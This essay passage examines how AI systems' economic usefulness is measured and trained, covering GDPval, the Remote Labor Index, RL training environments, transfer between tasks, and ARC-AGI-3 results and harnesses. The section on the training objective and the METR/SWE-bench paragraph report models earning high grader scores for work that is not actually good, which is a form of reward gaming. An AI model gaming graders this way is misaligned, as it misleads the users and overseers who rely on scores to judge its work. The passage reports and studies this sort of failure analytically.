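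Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts in 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 83% in March 2026.

These tasks still cover less than the Charter's definition requires. The 44 occupations account for less than a third of the roughly $10 trillion in annual American wages, and up to 40% of the work in those occupations isn't digital. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out tasks that need tacit knowledge, private personal data, a company's own software or conversation with other people. Their requests contain all the necessary context, which workers normally have to find themselves, and models did worse when the researchers removed some of it.

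A model doesn't have to win every time to be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries the model first and does the job alone if the results aren't good enough. In the simplest version, with one attempt, let r be the hours it takes to run the model and check its work, h the hours the job takes without it, and p the chance that the work is acceptable. The expected time is

r + (1 − p) × h

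so trying the model saves time whenever p × h is greater than r. For a seven-hour task with an hour of checking and an even chance of success, the expected time is four and a half hours. The saving is large, but it comes from a person with a good assistant, and the Charter's definition calls for systems that are "highly autonomous".

### The Remote Labor Index

A month after GDPval, a test of whole freelance projects gave a very different result. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animated advertisements, architectural plans, small video games, product designs and interactive charts. Mazeika and most of the team work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, or at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

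An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished project. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. The best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Many of the failed projects were incomplete, and some contained damaged or empty files. Others were complete, but their quality was too low for a paying client.

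| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 office occupations, 220 of them in the main results | 240 freelance projects, many in design, video, audio and architecture |
| Average human time | 7 hours | About 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| What graders decide | Which of two or more pieces of work is better | Whether a client would accept the work |
| Best result in autumn 2025 | 47.6% as good or better | 2.5% accepted |

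The agents in the right-hand column are a year old, and developers have released much stronger models since, so the 2.5% result is weak evidence of what today's systems can do. The gap between the columns still needs an explanation, because both results come from the same autumn and the same generation of models.

Length explains part of the gap. An average freelance project takes about four times as long as an average GDPval task. If it consisted of four separate parts, each with a 47.6% chance of being good enough, all four would succeed about 5% of the time (0.476⁴ ≈ 0.051), not far from the observed 2.5%. But a few very long projects pull up the average. The median project takes only 11.5 hours, and the same reasoning gives it a success rate of about 30%, so most of the gap must come from something else.

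The scoring accounts for some of it. Two GDPval graders agree with each other only 71% of the time. Suppose that one piece of work is always truly better and that each grader independently picks it with probability q. Two graders then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 71% when q is about 0.82. Graders this inconsistent would prefer a model's work about 18% of the time even if it were worse on every single task. This ignores ties and treats all disagreement as error, when some of it is surely taste, but it shows that a bad model would not score zero. On the Remote Labor Index, a client who asked for a working game and got one that doesn't start rejects it, and the bad model does score close to zero.

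The kind of work probably matters most. Office documents consist largely of text and numbers, which language models handle best. A freelance animator has to use specialised software and check by eye whether movements look natural, and the agents of 2025 were poor at both. GDPval leans towards well-paid office jobs and the Remote Labor Index towards projects that people buy online as finished files, so neither represents the whole economy.

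If an agent has a 2.5% chance of completing a 29-hour project, trying it first saves about three quarters of an hour on average (0.025 × 29). If checking the result takes longer than that, the client is better off going straight to a freelancer.

### Tests compared with employment

Other benchmarks match the distribution of paid work even less closely. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang and colleagues matched about 72,000 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to the 1,016 occupations in the US government's classification. They then compared each field's share of the tasks with its share of workers and pay. The tasks were heavily concentrated in programming, while most jobs and most wages were in other fields.

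Developers have good reasons to test programming so heavily. A program can check code automatically, and programmers understand their own work well enough to write tests for it. But the imbalance affects what a rising average means. Suppose programming makes up 60% of the test tasks and 5% of wages. If an agent's success rate on programming rises by 50 points and nothing else changes, its average on the tests rises by 30 points, while its average weighted by wages rises by 2.5. Developers also train models on the kinds of task they can test, so what the models learn may be imbalanced in the same way.

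Reweighting can correct the average only for occupations that have test tasks. If nobody has written a test for hotel managers, reweighting cannot show how well an agent would manage a hotel.

### Is a job just a bundle of tasks?

All these measurements divide work into separate tasks. A common objection is that an employee does more than complete assignments. An accountant may notice that the client has asked the wrong question, remember what went wrong last year, or refuse to sign. Tests that supply a request with the right files attached don't measure any of this. Even the Remote Labor Index starts from a finished brief, although getting a client to say what they want can be the hardest part of a freelancer's job.

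Radiology is the best-known example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would read scans better than they could. Software became very good at finding many kinds of abnormality, yet ten years later hospitals in several countries can't find enough radiologists. Besides reading images, radiologists decide which scan a patient needs, discuss unclear findings with other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the report.

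A defender of task-based measurement can answer that all of these are tasks too, and that if the list is too short, it should be extended. Researchers can add "find out what the client wants" and "decide which scan to order" and test a system on them. Patwardhan and colleagues plan interactive versions of GDPval for this reason.

A longer list of tasks works for duties that somebody can name. It works less well for "deal with whatever comes up", which presents the same difficulty that adaptability raised in the subtraction test. It also doesn't help where the tasks depend on one another. A barrister who argues a case in court has to know the documents. If software reads them for her, she must either read them herself as well or argue from a summary, so automating nine tenths of the reading may save her much less than nine tenths of the time.

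The second answer is that employers can change the job. In the 1960s, plant breeders developed a tougher tomato that ripened all at once, so a fairly crude machine could harvest a whole field in one pass. Most of California's tomato pickers lost their jobs, even though the machine could not handle soft fruit as gently as they did. An insurer could likewise redesign its claims forms so that software no longer has to work out what a customer means.

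How far a job can be redesigned for machines depends on what the customer is paying for. A cannery needs tomatoes and doesn't care who or what picked them. A patient may want a doctor who can answer questions and be held responsible in court, and a hospital can't redesign that part of the job unless the law changes or patients become willing to accept something else.

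## Training on one valuable task after another

If jobs consist largely of tasks, a developer can try to teach a model those tasks one by one, starting with the most valuable. The developer finds a skill the model lacks, builds or buys an environment where the model can practise it, adds that environment to the next training run, and then looks for another missing skill. This could produce a single model that does many jobs, even though its developer chose and tested the capabilities separately.

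The model practises in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic graders. An environment for bookkeeping might contain a copy of an accounting program, a folder of invoices and a request to close the month's accounts. The model tries the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in higher-scoring attempts more likely.

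The algorithm learns from differences between attempts, so it needs some that succeed and some that fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts include both is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

In 64 attempts, a model has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once on a task it gets right one time in ten, but only about a 6% chance on a task it gets right one time in a thousand. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) says RL started working on language models partly because they had become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

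Developers first trained models on mathematics problems, which are easy to grade, and have since moved on to tasks in fields such as healthcare and financial modelling. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, developers have to build most of these tasks from scratch.

### How Mechanize builds a task

Mechanize, a company in San Francisco, builds RL environments for software engineering and sells them to the leading AI laboratories. Mechanize says that one engineer takes about a week to make a task, and that each task has to capture an important ability that the best current models lack. New employees usually make their first tasks too easy, so the company advises them to make their ideas ten times harder.

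The grader takes most of the week. Ordinary software tests are reliable, but the instructions must then specify every detail that the tests check. A language model that grades with a list of criteria is more flexible but may give the same work different scores. Mechanize combines the two.

To find out why models fail, the engineer also reads records of many attempts. In one useful failure, a model writes English text directly into a program that is supposed to support several languages. In a useless one, the model was told to "push its work to the main branch", and it made its own copy of the project and pushed the work there. The grader checked only the original project and gave the work zero. Training on that score would have taught the model about the grader's mistake rather than about programming.

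Mechanize's job advert *Software Engineer* lists a base salary of $350,000, so a week of an engineer's time costs at least $6,700. Mechanize expects that making later tasks will take whole teams, though AI already does some of this work.

### Replication training

Mechanize's founders doubt that this approach can supply enough practice. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate how much practice a model would need for its developer to use as much computing power on RL as on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person taking five minutes on each would need about six years without a break. A thousand times as much computing would proportionally require 6,000 years of tasks, and Barnett and colleagues think the figure will be nearer 10,000.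 If each task took as long to build as to do, building them all would take about 42,000 years of engineers' work at 40 hours a week, and base salaries alone would come to nearly $15 billion.

They propose replication training, in which a model gets a detailed description of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves exactly the same way. If the original encrypts files, the grader can give both programs the same thousand files and compare the results. To succeed, the model has to follow long instructions, notice its own mistakes and keep working on projects that might take a person a month.

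Barnett and colleagues admit that good tests would still take a lot of engineering and that programmers rarely need an exact copy of something. They also doubt that replication training would automate all labour, because a model that can build anything from a precise description may be bad at management or at planning outside software.

### What the training objective leaves open

Let r_i(θ) be the average score on task i of a model with parameters θ, and let w_i be the task's weight, such as its share of economic value. The developer tries to make this sum as large as possible:

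J(θ) = w₁r₁(θ) + w₂r₂(θ) + … + w_N r_N(θ)

Raising J is distribution fitting. It improves the model's average performance on the chosen tasks but doesn't guarantee improvement on others. Tasks outside the list have a weight of zero, so two models with the same J can perform completely differently on them. J also doesn't depend on how much practice the model needed. A model that learned bookkeeping from ten examples scores no higher than an equally accurate one that needed ten million, although the first would be far more useful to a company with an unusual accounting system.

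Graders assign the scores, so J also rewards work that gets a high score without being good. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) points out that a simple scoring script can't determine whether an AI would make a good lawyer.

Training can still improve tasks that are not on the list. A small training step of size η changes the score on an untrained task j by approximately

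Δr_j ≈ η × (w₁ g_j·g₁ + w₂ g_j·g₂ + … + w_N g_j·g_N)

Here g_i is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the score on task i fastest. The product g_j·g₁ is positive if changes that help task 1 also tend to help task j, which gives transfer. It is negative if they tend to harm task j, which gives the kind of interference that DeepMind found with Gato on *Boxing*. Nothing in the objective pushes the products for untrained tasks to be positive, so the developer has to hope that the tasks are similar enough.

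### How much of the work a list can cover

Some invented numbers show why transfer matters so much. Suppose there are 100,000 types of task, and the value of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth is worth a tenth as much as the first. The top n types then account for this share of all value:

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100,000)

Training on the top 1,000 task types covers 7.49/12.09, or about 62%, of the value, and training on the top 10,000 covers about 81%. Each tenfold increase in the number of trained types adds only 19 percentage points. Covering 95% of the value takes about 55,000 types.

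Now suppose that training on one type of task also brings nine other types up to the same standard, and that no type is brought up twice. The result depends on which nine types they are.

| Types trained, from the top | Value covered without transfer | Nine others each, the most valuable left | Nine others each, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 62% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 81% | 65% |
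| 10,000 | 81% | 100% | 100% |

If training on 1,000 types of task transfers to the next most valuable types, it is worth as much as training on 10,000 types without transfer. Transfer from 1,000 types to random others adds little, because most of the remaining types are worth almost nothing.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would buy 100,000 environments at $10,000 each, and thinks AI companies could plausibly spend that much. If each type of task needed only one environment, the money would pay for the entire list and transfer would hardly matter. If each type needed 100, it would pay for the top 1,000. Nobody has published how many environments each type needs, and the number probably varies a lot between tasks. The value of each task would also shift as machines took over the top of the list, as happened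 when machines took over farming.

### A return to expert systems?

Millidge thinks the need for so much specially made data is a bad sign. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Their architectures are almost the same, but Qwen3 is far better at the tasks people test. He attributes most of the improvement to its training data, which contain large amounts of mathematics, code and questions made to resemble those tasks. He likens Llama 2 to a child who has wandered in from the jungle to sit an exam, and Qwen3 to one whose parents have prepared it for that exam since birth.

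Millidge describes the current method as a large-scale return to expert systems. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers interviewed doctors and other specialists and wrote their knowledge down as rules. Companies now pay specialists to record their reasoning and help build environments. He thinks this suggests that the models lack the "critical core of learning" that an AGI would need. Covering all human knowledge and skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and he thinks superintelligence is unlikely to emerge from it suddenly.

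Millidge offers no detailed evidence but proposes an experiment that would train old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same amount of computing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a similar comparison, using model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and collections of web text from 2019 to 2025. On the simplest reading of its results, better data produced most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, though the article calls this reading naive. The result supports Millidge on the importance of data, but it can't show that today's models lack a core of learning, because better data would also help a model that had one.

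One reply to Millidge on the forum LessWrong accepts much of what he says about data but draws the opposite conclusion. On this view, AI companies have built a process that finds valuable skills their models lack and trains the models in them, and they could keep running it until it has automated most jobs, perhaps within a decade or so. The models might never deserve the name AGI, because they would still learn much less efficiently than a human brain, but employers could replace people with them even so.

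The reply adds that Claude has improved at the video game Pokémon without, as far as the writer knows, training on it. If models generalise more as they practise more varied tasks, each new task may need less training than the one before, until a few examples are enough. The reply compares this to reaching "escape velocity". AI programmers are also starting to speed up environment building. If the current method does stop producing improvements, faster research might find a replacement within a few years.

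Whether there is an escape velocity depends on whether the savings continue. Suppose each batch of 1,000 tasks reduces the training needed for the next batch by a tenth. An unlimited number of batches would then require only ten times as much training as the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10). But if the training needed for a batch falls to half and stays there, every further batch requires that same amount, and the developer never reaches escape velocity. The reply expresses uncertainty about which hypothesis is right and raises the question of whether transfer grows as models become larger and practise more varied tasks.

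The comparison with expert systems exaggerates the difficulty of transfer between tasks. A rule about diagnosing meningitis was no use to a program that configured computers, but a neural network uses many of the same parameters for both jobs, so what it learns from one can help with the other. Millidge's argument about cost is stronger, at least until someone can measure how much transfer there is.

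### Learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), an investor in Mechanize, turned Millidge's worry into a dilemma. He argues that teaching models Excel in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was an image-classification problem and easy to train for. Patel replies that it isn't worth training one model for the way a laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task. Employers value human assistants because they can pick up all these tasks from a few explanations.

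The dilemma leaves out a middle possibility, in which varied practice gradually makes models better at learning on the job. Even if models learn well, teaching a common tool once can be more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and terminals but thinks most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

A commenter on Patel's essay suggests treating the AI company as the learner. A model might need a thousand times as much experience as a person, but the company can run tens of thousands of copies, collect their experience and build new training environments for the tasks they fail at. If a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a job, the model would need a million, which ten thousand copies could collect in 100 hours. The commenter admits that this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into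 a thousand different wars.

### Evidence on transfer from RL

Barnett and colleagues agree that RL currently produces skills that transfer poorly beyond the training environments. They expect transfer to improve when developers train models on thousands of varied environments, as it improved for language models with GPT-3. Developers fine-tuned earlier language models for each task, but GPT-3 could do many tasks when given a few examples in its prompt.

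The comparison is reasonable, but the text already existed and covered nearly every subject, while environments cover only what somebody builds. Under replication training, most of them would be about software. Besiroglu and colleagues themselves note that AlphaGo Zero used more computing power than GPT-3 and learned only Go.

Experiments from 2025 found that training in one field sometimes improved performance in others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little in other fields. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general skills.

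*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) across six domains. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science when RL trained them on other domains. To improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, they needed training on those tasks specifically. The first three domains are common in pretraining text and the other three are rare, so RL may partly be bringing out abilities that a model already had.

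Yue and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The RL-trained models did better than the models they started from when given one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given many attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for longer, and it solved some problems that the original model failed however many attempts it had. All these experiments used small open models and far fewer environments than the large laboratories have. The laboratories publish little about what they train on, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model gained a new skill by practising it or by transfer from other tasks.

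In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed says he has seen no convincing evidence of broad transfer from RL after more than a year of heavy investment in it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is much more optimistic about the pace of AI progress, but also says that generalisation from RL still seems fairly limited.

A model that learns to meet a grader's standard must also produce work that meets the customer's. The evaluation organisation METR gave an agent real programming tasks and hid the tests from it (*Research Update*, 2025). People then judged whether a project could accept the code without substantial extra work. The agent often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use, because of missing tests or poor formatting. Reed cites a related finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic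 grader accepts on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark.

Greenblatt thinks better RL environments caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already includes their effect. Developers may need to keep investing in environments just to maintain the current pace. This argument doesn't depend on how far RL training transfers to other tasks.

### Tasks that nobody can replay

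Besides an automatic grader, the model needs a way to practise the task thousands of times. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, calls a task "grindable" if many copies of a model can attempt it from exactly the same starting point. Programming is grindable because each copy can have an identical set of files. Shopping on Amazon is easy to check, since the right item either arrives or doesn't, but it isn't grindable because Amazon would notice and block a thousand agents going through its checkout.

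Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why models learned to use ordinary computer programs more slowly than they learned to write code. Developers can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for models to practice on, and they can build more as AI gets better at programming. They have no such imitation for winning a court case, starting a company or getting a candidate elected. Each of these takes months or years, and a model can't go back to the start and try a different approach under the same conditions.

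Models have to learn such tasks from few examples, but Patel estimates that during training they need about a million times as much data as people do to learn the same thing. Optimists answer that a developer needs to train a model only once, and that the trained model can then learn quickly from what it reads during a session. With a large enough context (the text and other input it can use at one time), it might spend six months in a job without any change to its parameters.

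Patel doubts that this would work, because of the memory required. Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, while its parameters hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of its training text. An hour of video is around a million tokens, which would take 320 gigabytes at Llama's rate. Newer designs can compress the context, but Patel thinks a worker has to turn experience into a few lasting lessons.

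One method he describes is on-policy self-distillation. After a week's work, a copy of the model that still has the whole week in its context acts as the teacher. Training then adjusts the parameters of a copy without that record so that it makes the same predictions. This requires no grader or replay, but the teacher must have drawn the right lessons from the week. A model can misjudge why it succeeded, just as a trial lawyer may learn the wrong lesson from winning one case.

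### Which occupations RL can teach

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimated how suitable every American occupation is for this kind of training. They had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate 17,951 tasks from O\*NET, the database OpenAI used in choosing occupations for GDPval. A task that requires a body gets zero. Every other task gets a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight properties:

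- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information the model can observe
- how little the task varies from one case to the next
- how short the chain of decisions is
- how quickly and precisely feedback arrives
- whether the model can work through programming interfaces
- whether the task leaves a product that a grader can inspect

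If S is the average of the eight scores, the task's RL feasibility is

RL = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance to the job. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed closely by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero. Computing and mathematical jobs average 56 as a broad group, and construction jobs average 8. Scores are highest in the upper middle of the wage distribution and among mid-level staff, and executives have the lowest scores of any seniority level.

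Earlier researchers had asked whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations, the new index has a correlation of 0.91 with one of their measures. Most of this correlation comes from physical work, which scores low on both, and among digital tasks it is only 0.38. Chief executives and musicians score high on the older measure but lower on RL feasibility, because success in their work is subjective and hard to simulate. Air traffic controllers and power plant operators show the opposite pattern, because they write little but their instruments quickly show whether a decision worked.

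Because the formula averages a task's scores, it can rate a task as highly feasible even when the lack of a simulator may make RL training impossible. This weakness matters for Patel's argument. A task that scores 10 on seven properties and 1 on simulation averages 8.875, which gives it a feasibility of 87.5, higher than any occupation's. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe a simulated setting as a prerequisite, which suggests multiplying by the simulation score or setting a minimum for it. Such cases are probably rare, since tasks that score well on one property usually score well on most others.

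Two other language models produced almost the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97, but all three could make the same mistakes about what accountants do, for example. Nobody has yet checked the index against jobs that RL has automated. Jobs in a high-scoring occupation may also remain, because an airport may not be allowed to replace its controllers, and an environment is a fixed cost that may never pay for itself in a small or badly paid occupation.

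### Automating AI research first

A developer who can't build training environments for every occupation could train a system to do AI research and let it work out how to learn the rest. Reed quotes Sam Altman as saying that "perhaps nothing is quite as significant" as using AI to speed up AI research. Under this plan, each generation of AI systems in a data centre would build successors that are better at research, and broad superintelligence would soon follow.

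Reed thinks the plan would fail at the last step. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An isolated AI could keep raising its scores on its own tests without becoming better at running a company or designing a drone for the front line.

Reed's first premise is that models become good at what they practise, and most human work leaves little to practise on. Programming is an exception because the internet contains the code itself, whereas for most other work it contains descriptions and advice. His example is that Claude can write convincing strategy tips for the board game *Dominion* but isn't great at playing it. A better learning algorithm learns more from each example, but it doesn't help when there are no examples.

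Reed argues that simulation would not solve this, because simulating success requires knowing what it looks like. Some information doesn't exist until people act. A company finds out whether customers want a product at a given price by offering it to them, and computation in a data centre can't replace their decisions. He concludes that AI companies would have to put their systems to work throughout the economy before they could reach superintelligence in most fields.

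Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the most detailed reply. It distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, were developed for text and also work for sound, images and robots. Like Hassabis, Forethought points out how much people do with brains that evolved for hunting. If automated researchers found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, it would probably work on real jobs too.

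That algorithm would still need data, but far less. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would produce more than 300 years of experience per occupation. Companies might refuse to share this data, so Forethought suggests exclusive agreements under which the resulting AI works only for the company that supplied it. Forethought expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the rapid advance in AI research.

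This answers Reed's point about the amount of data better than his point about information that doesn't exist yet. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator and played tens of millions of games against itself, so it is poor evidence about elections or new products. Human learning is better evidence because people manage with few attempts. But they learn those jobs by doing them, often slowly. An AI that learned equally well from each attempt might have to wait just as long for a verdict or an election result, though it could make up some of the time by sharing what each copy learned with all the others.

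Patel objects to an earlier step in the plan. He finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build it. He also points out that the AI companies are teaching their models to make consultants' slides, which would be unnecessary if they expected such researchers to solve everything soon. This second argument is weak, because a company may want the income from slides while it waits, or may be hedging. As for the first argument, the LessWrong reply to Millidge notes that AI doesn't have to make the discovery alone, since it could speed up the people already looking.

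Forethought also expects two problems to slow this process. Today's models learned current research methods from millions of human-written explanations and programs. No such collection exists for a method that AI has just invented, so models that learn inefficiently may not learn the new method well. Once AI has surpassed human experts, they also can't supply better examples. Forethought doesn't think these problems would stop the process, and would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it took.

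It is less confident that AI research can be automated. If RL continues to generalise poorly, developers may have to build environments for many separate parts of a researcher's work, including judging which experiments are worth running. The plan to avoid training on one task after another would then begin with that kind of training for AI research.

Forethought proposes developing learning methods on some digital tasks and testing them on very different ones. For example, researchers could test a method that learned efficiently from mathematics and code on *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. Success would be good evidence against the idea that every skill needs its own training environments. However, a model can retry tasks on a government computer system, so success there would be weaker evidence about tasks that allow only one attempt,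 such as persuading a jury.

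## ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra: testing how fast a system learns

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. He considered skill at chess or bookkeeping a product of intelligence, not intelligence itself. The paper anticipated much of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

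### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

I = average over tasks T of [ w × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ], where Σ adds up the possible curricula C

- T is a task from a set that the tester chooses, and w is the value of reaching a required level of skill at it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning a course of experience that can bring the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability.
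- GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the curriculum doesn't already contain.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system knew at the start.
- E stands for experience, the amount of relevant information the system takes in while learning.

Suppose two systems learn a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.15 of experience and the other 0.4, the first scores 0.5/0.25 = 2 and the second 0.5/0.5 = 1.

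Under the formula, skill gained from unlimited training data does not raise the score. For example, a developer can store the right move for every position in noughts and crosses, and the resulting program will never lose. But its training already contains the whole solution, so GD and the score are both zero. Nobody can list every situation in a more complex job, but a developer with enough data can cover most of them, which pushes GD towards zero while E grows.

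Chollet measures these shares by the length of the shortest programs that solve the task, so nobody can calculate them exactly, as with Legg and Hutter's measure. He therefore built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), and designed it to keep priors and experience small.

### From coloured grids to games

Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be inside one another. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required longer chains of reasoning. An average task took people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

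Language models that reason before answering eventually did well on both. Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of this. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Developers can also use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on them.

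ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers also checked that the games differed enough, and considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

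The public can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test companies' models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones.

The score depends on the number of actions. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation took a good but not exceptional player's count as the baseline for each level. If the baseline is h actions and the AI finishes in a, its score for the level is

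S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline player therefore gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for level 1 to 5 for level 5. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on level 1, needs twice as many actions on level 2 and three times as many on level 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × ¼ + 3 × 1/9) / 15, or about 12%. Even if it matched the baseline on all three levels, it would get only 40%.

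The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

### Six months of scores

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a top score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, under rules that used the second-best human as the baseline. In April the foundation relaxed the baseline and began to give some credit for beating it. Claude Opus 4.6 led under the new rules with 0.50%.

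OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. On 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% and completed five public games that no model had finished before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a format for acting, and 99.9% with a different harness.

### What the second harness adds

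OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its engineers found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written beside them, but it had to work out the state of the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

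The engineers switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the record gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games.

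Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them and the company reports them clearly. The foundation's earlier tests show why it objects to custom harnesses. A harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

By September the foundation was testing Astra both ways. The "Provider Adapter" harness keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons:

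| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning matters a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. But with the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible replies, which that harness keeps.

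Astra's 62.7% is the figure to compare with Sol's 7.8% or Opus 5's 30.16%, because all three models had the same minimal interface. This score also measures how well a model chooses what to write down, which the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to do without help. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses.

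The 99.9% score is the better figure for customers who want to know what Astra can do with the memory that OpenAI sells with it. It is also a fairer comparison with human scores, since the human testers could remember their earlier moves. The adapter gives no hints about the games, so the model still has to discover the rules.

In the adapter runs at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This also changed the foundation's expectations. It had thought AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Astra took notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", recorded a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms.

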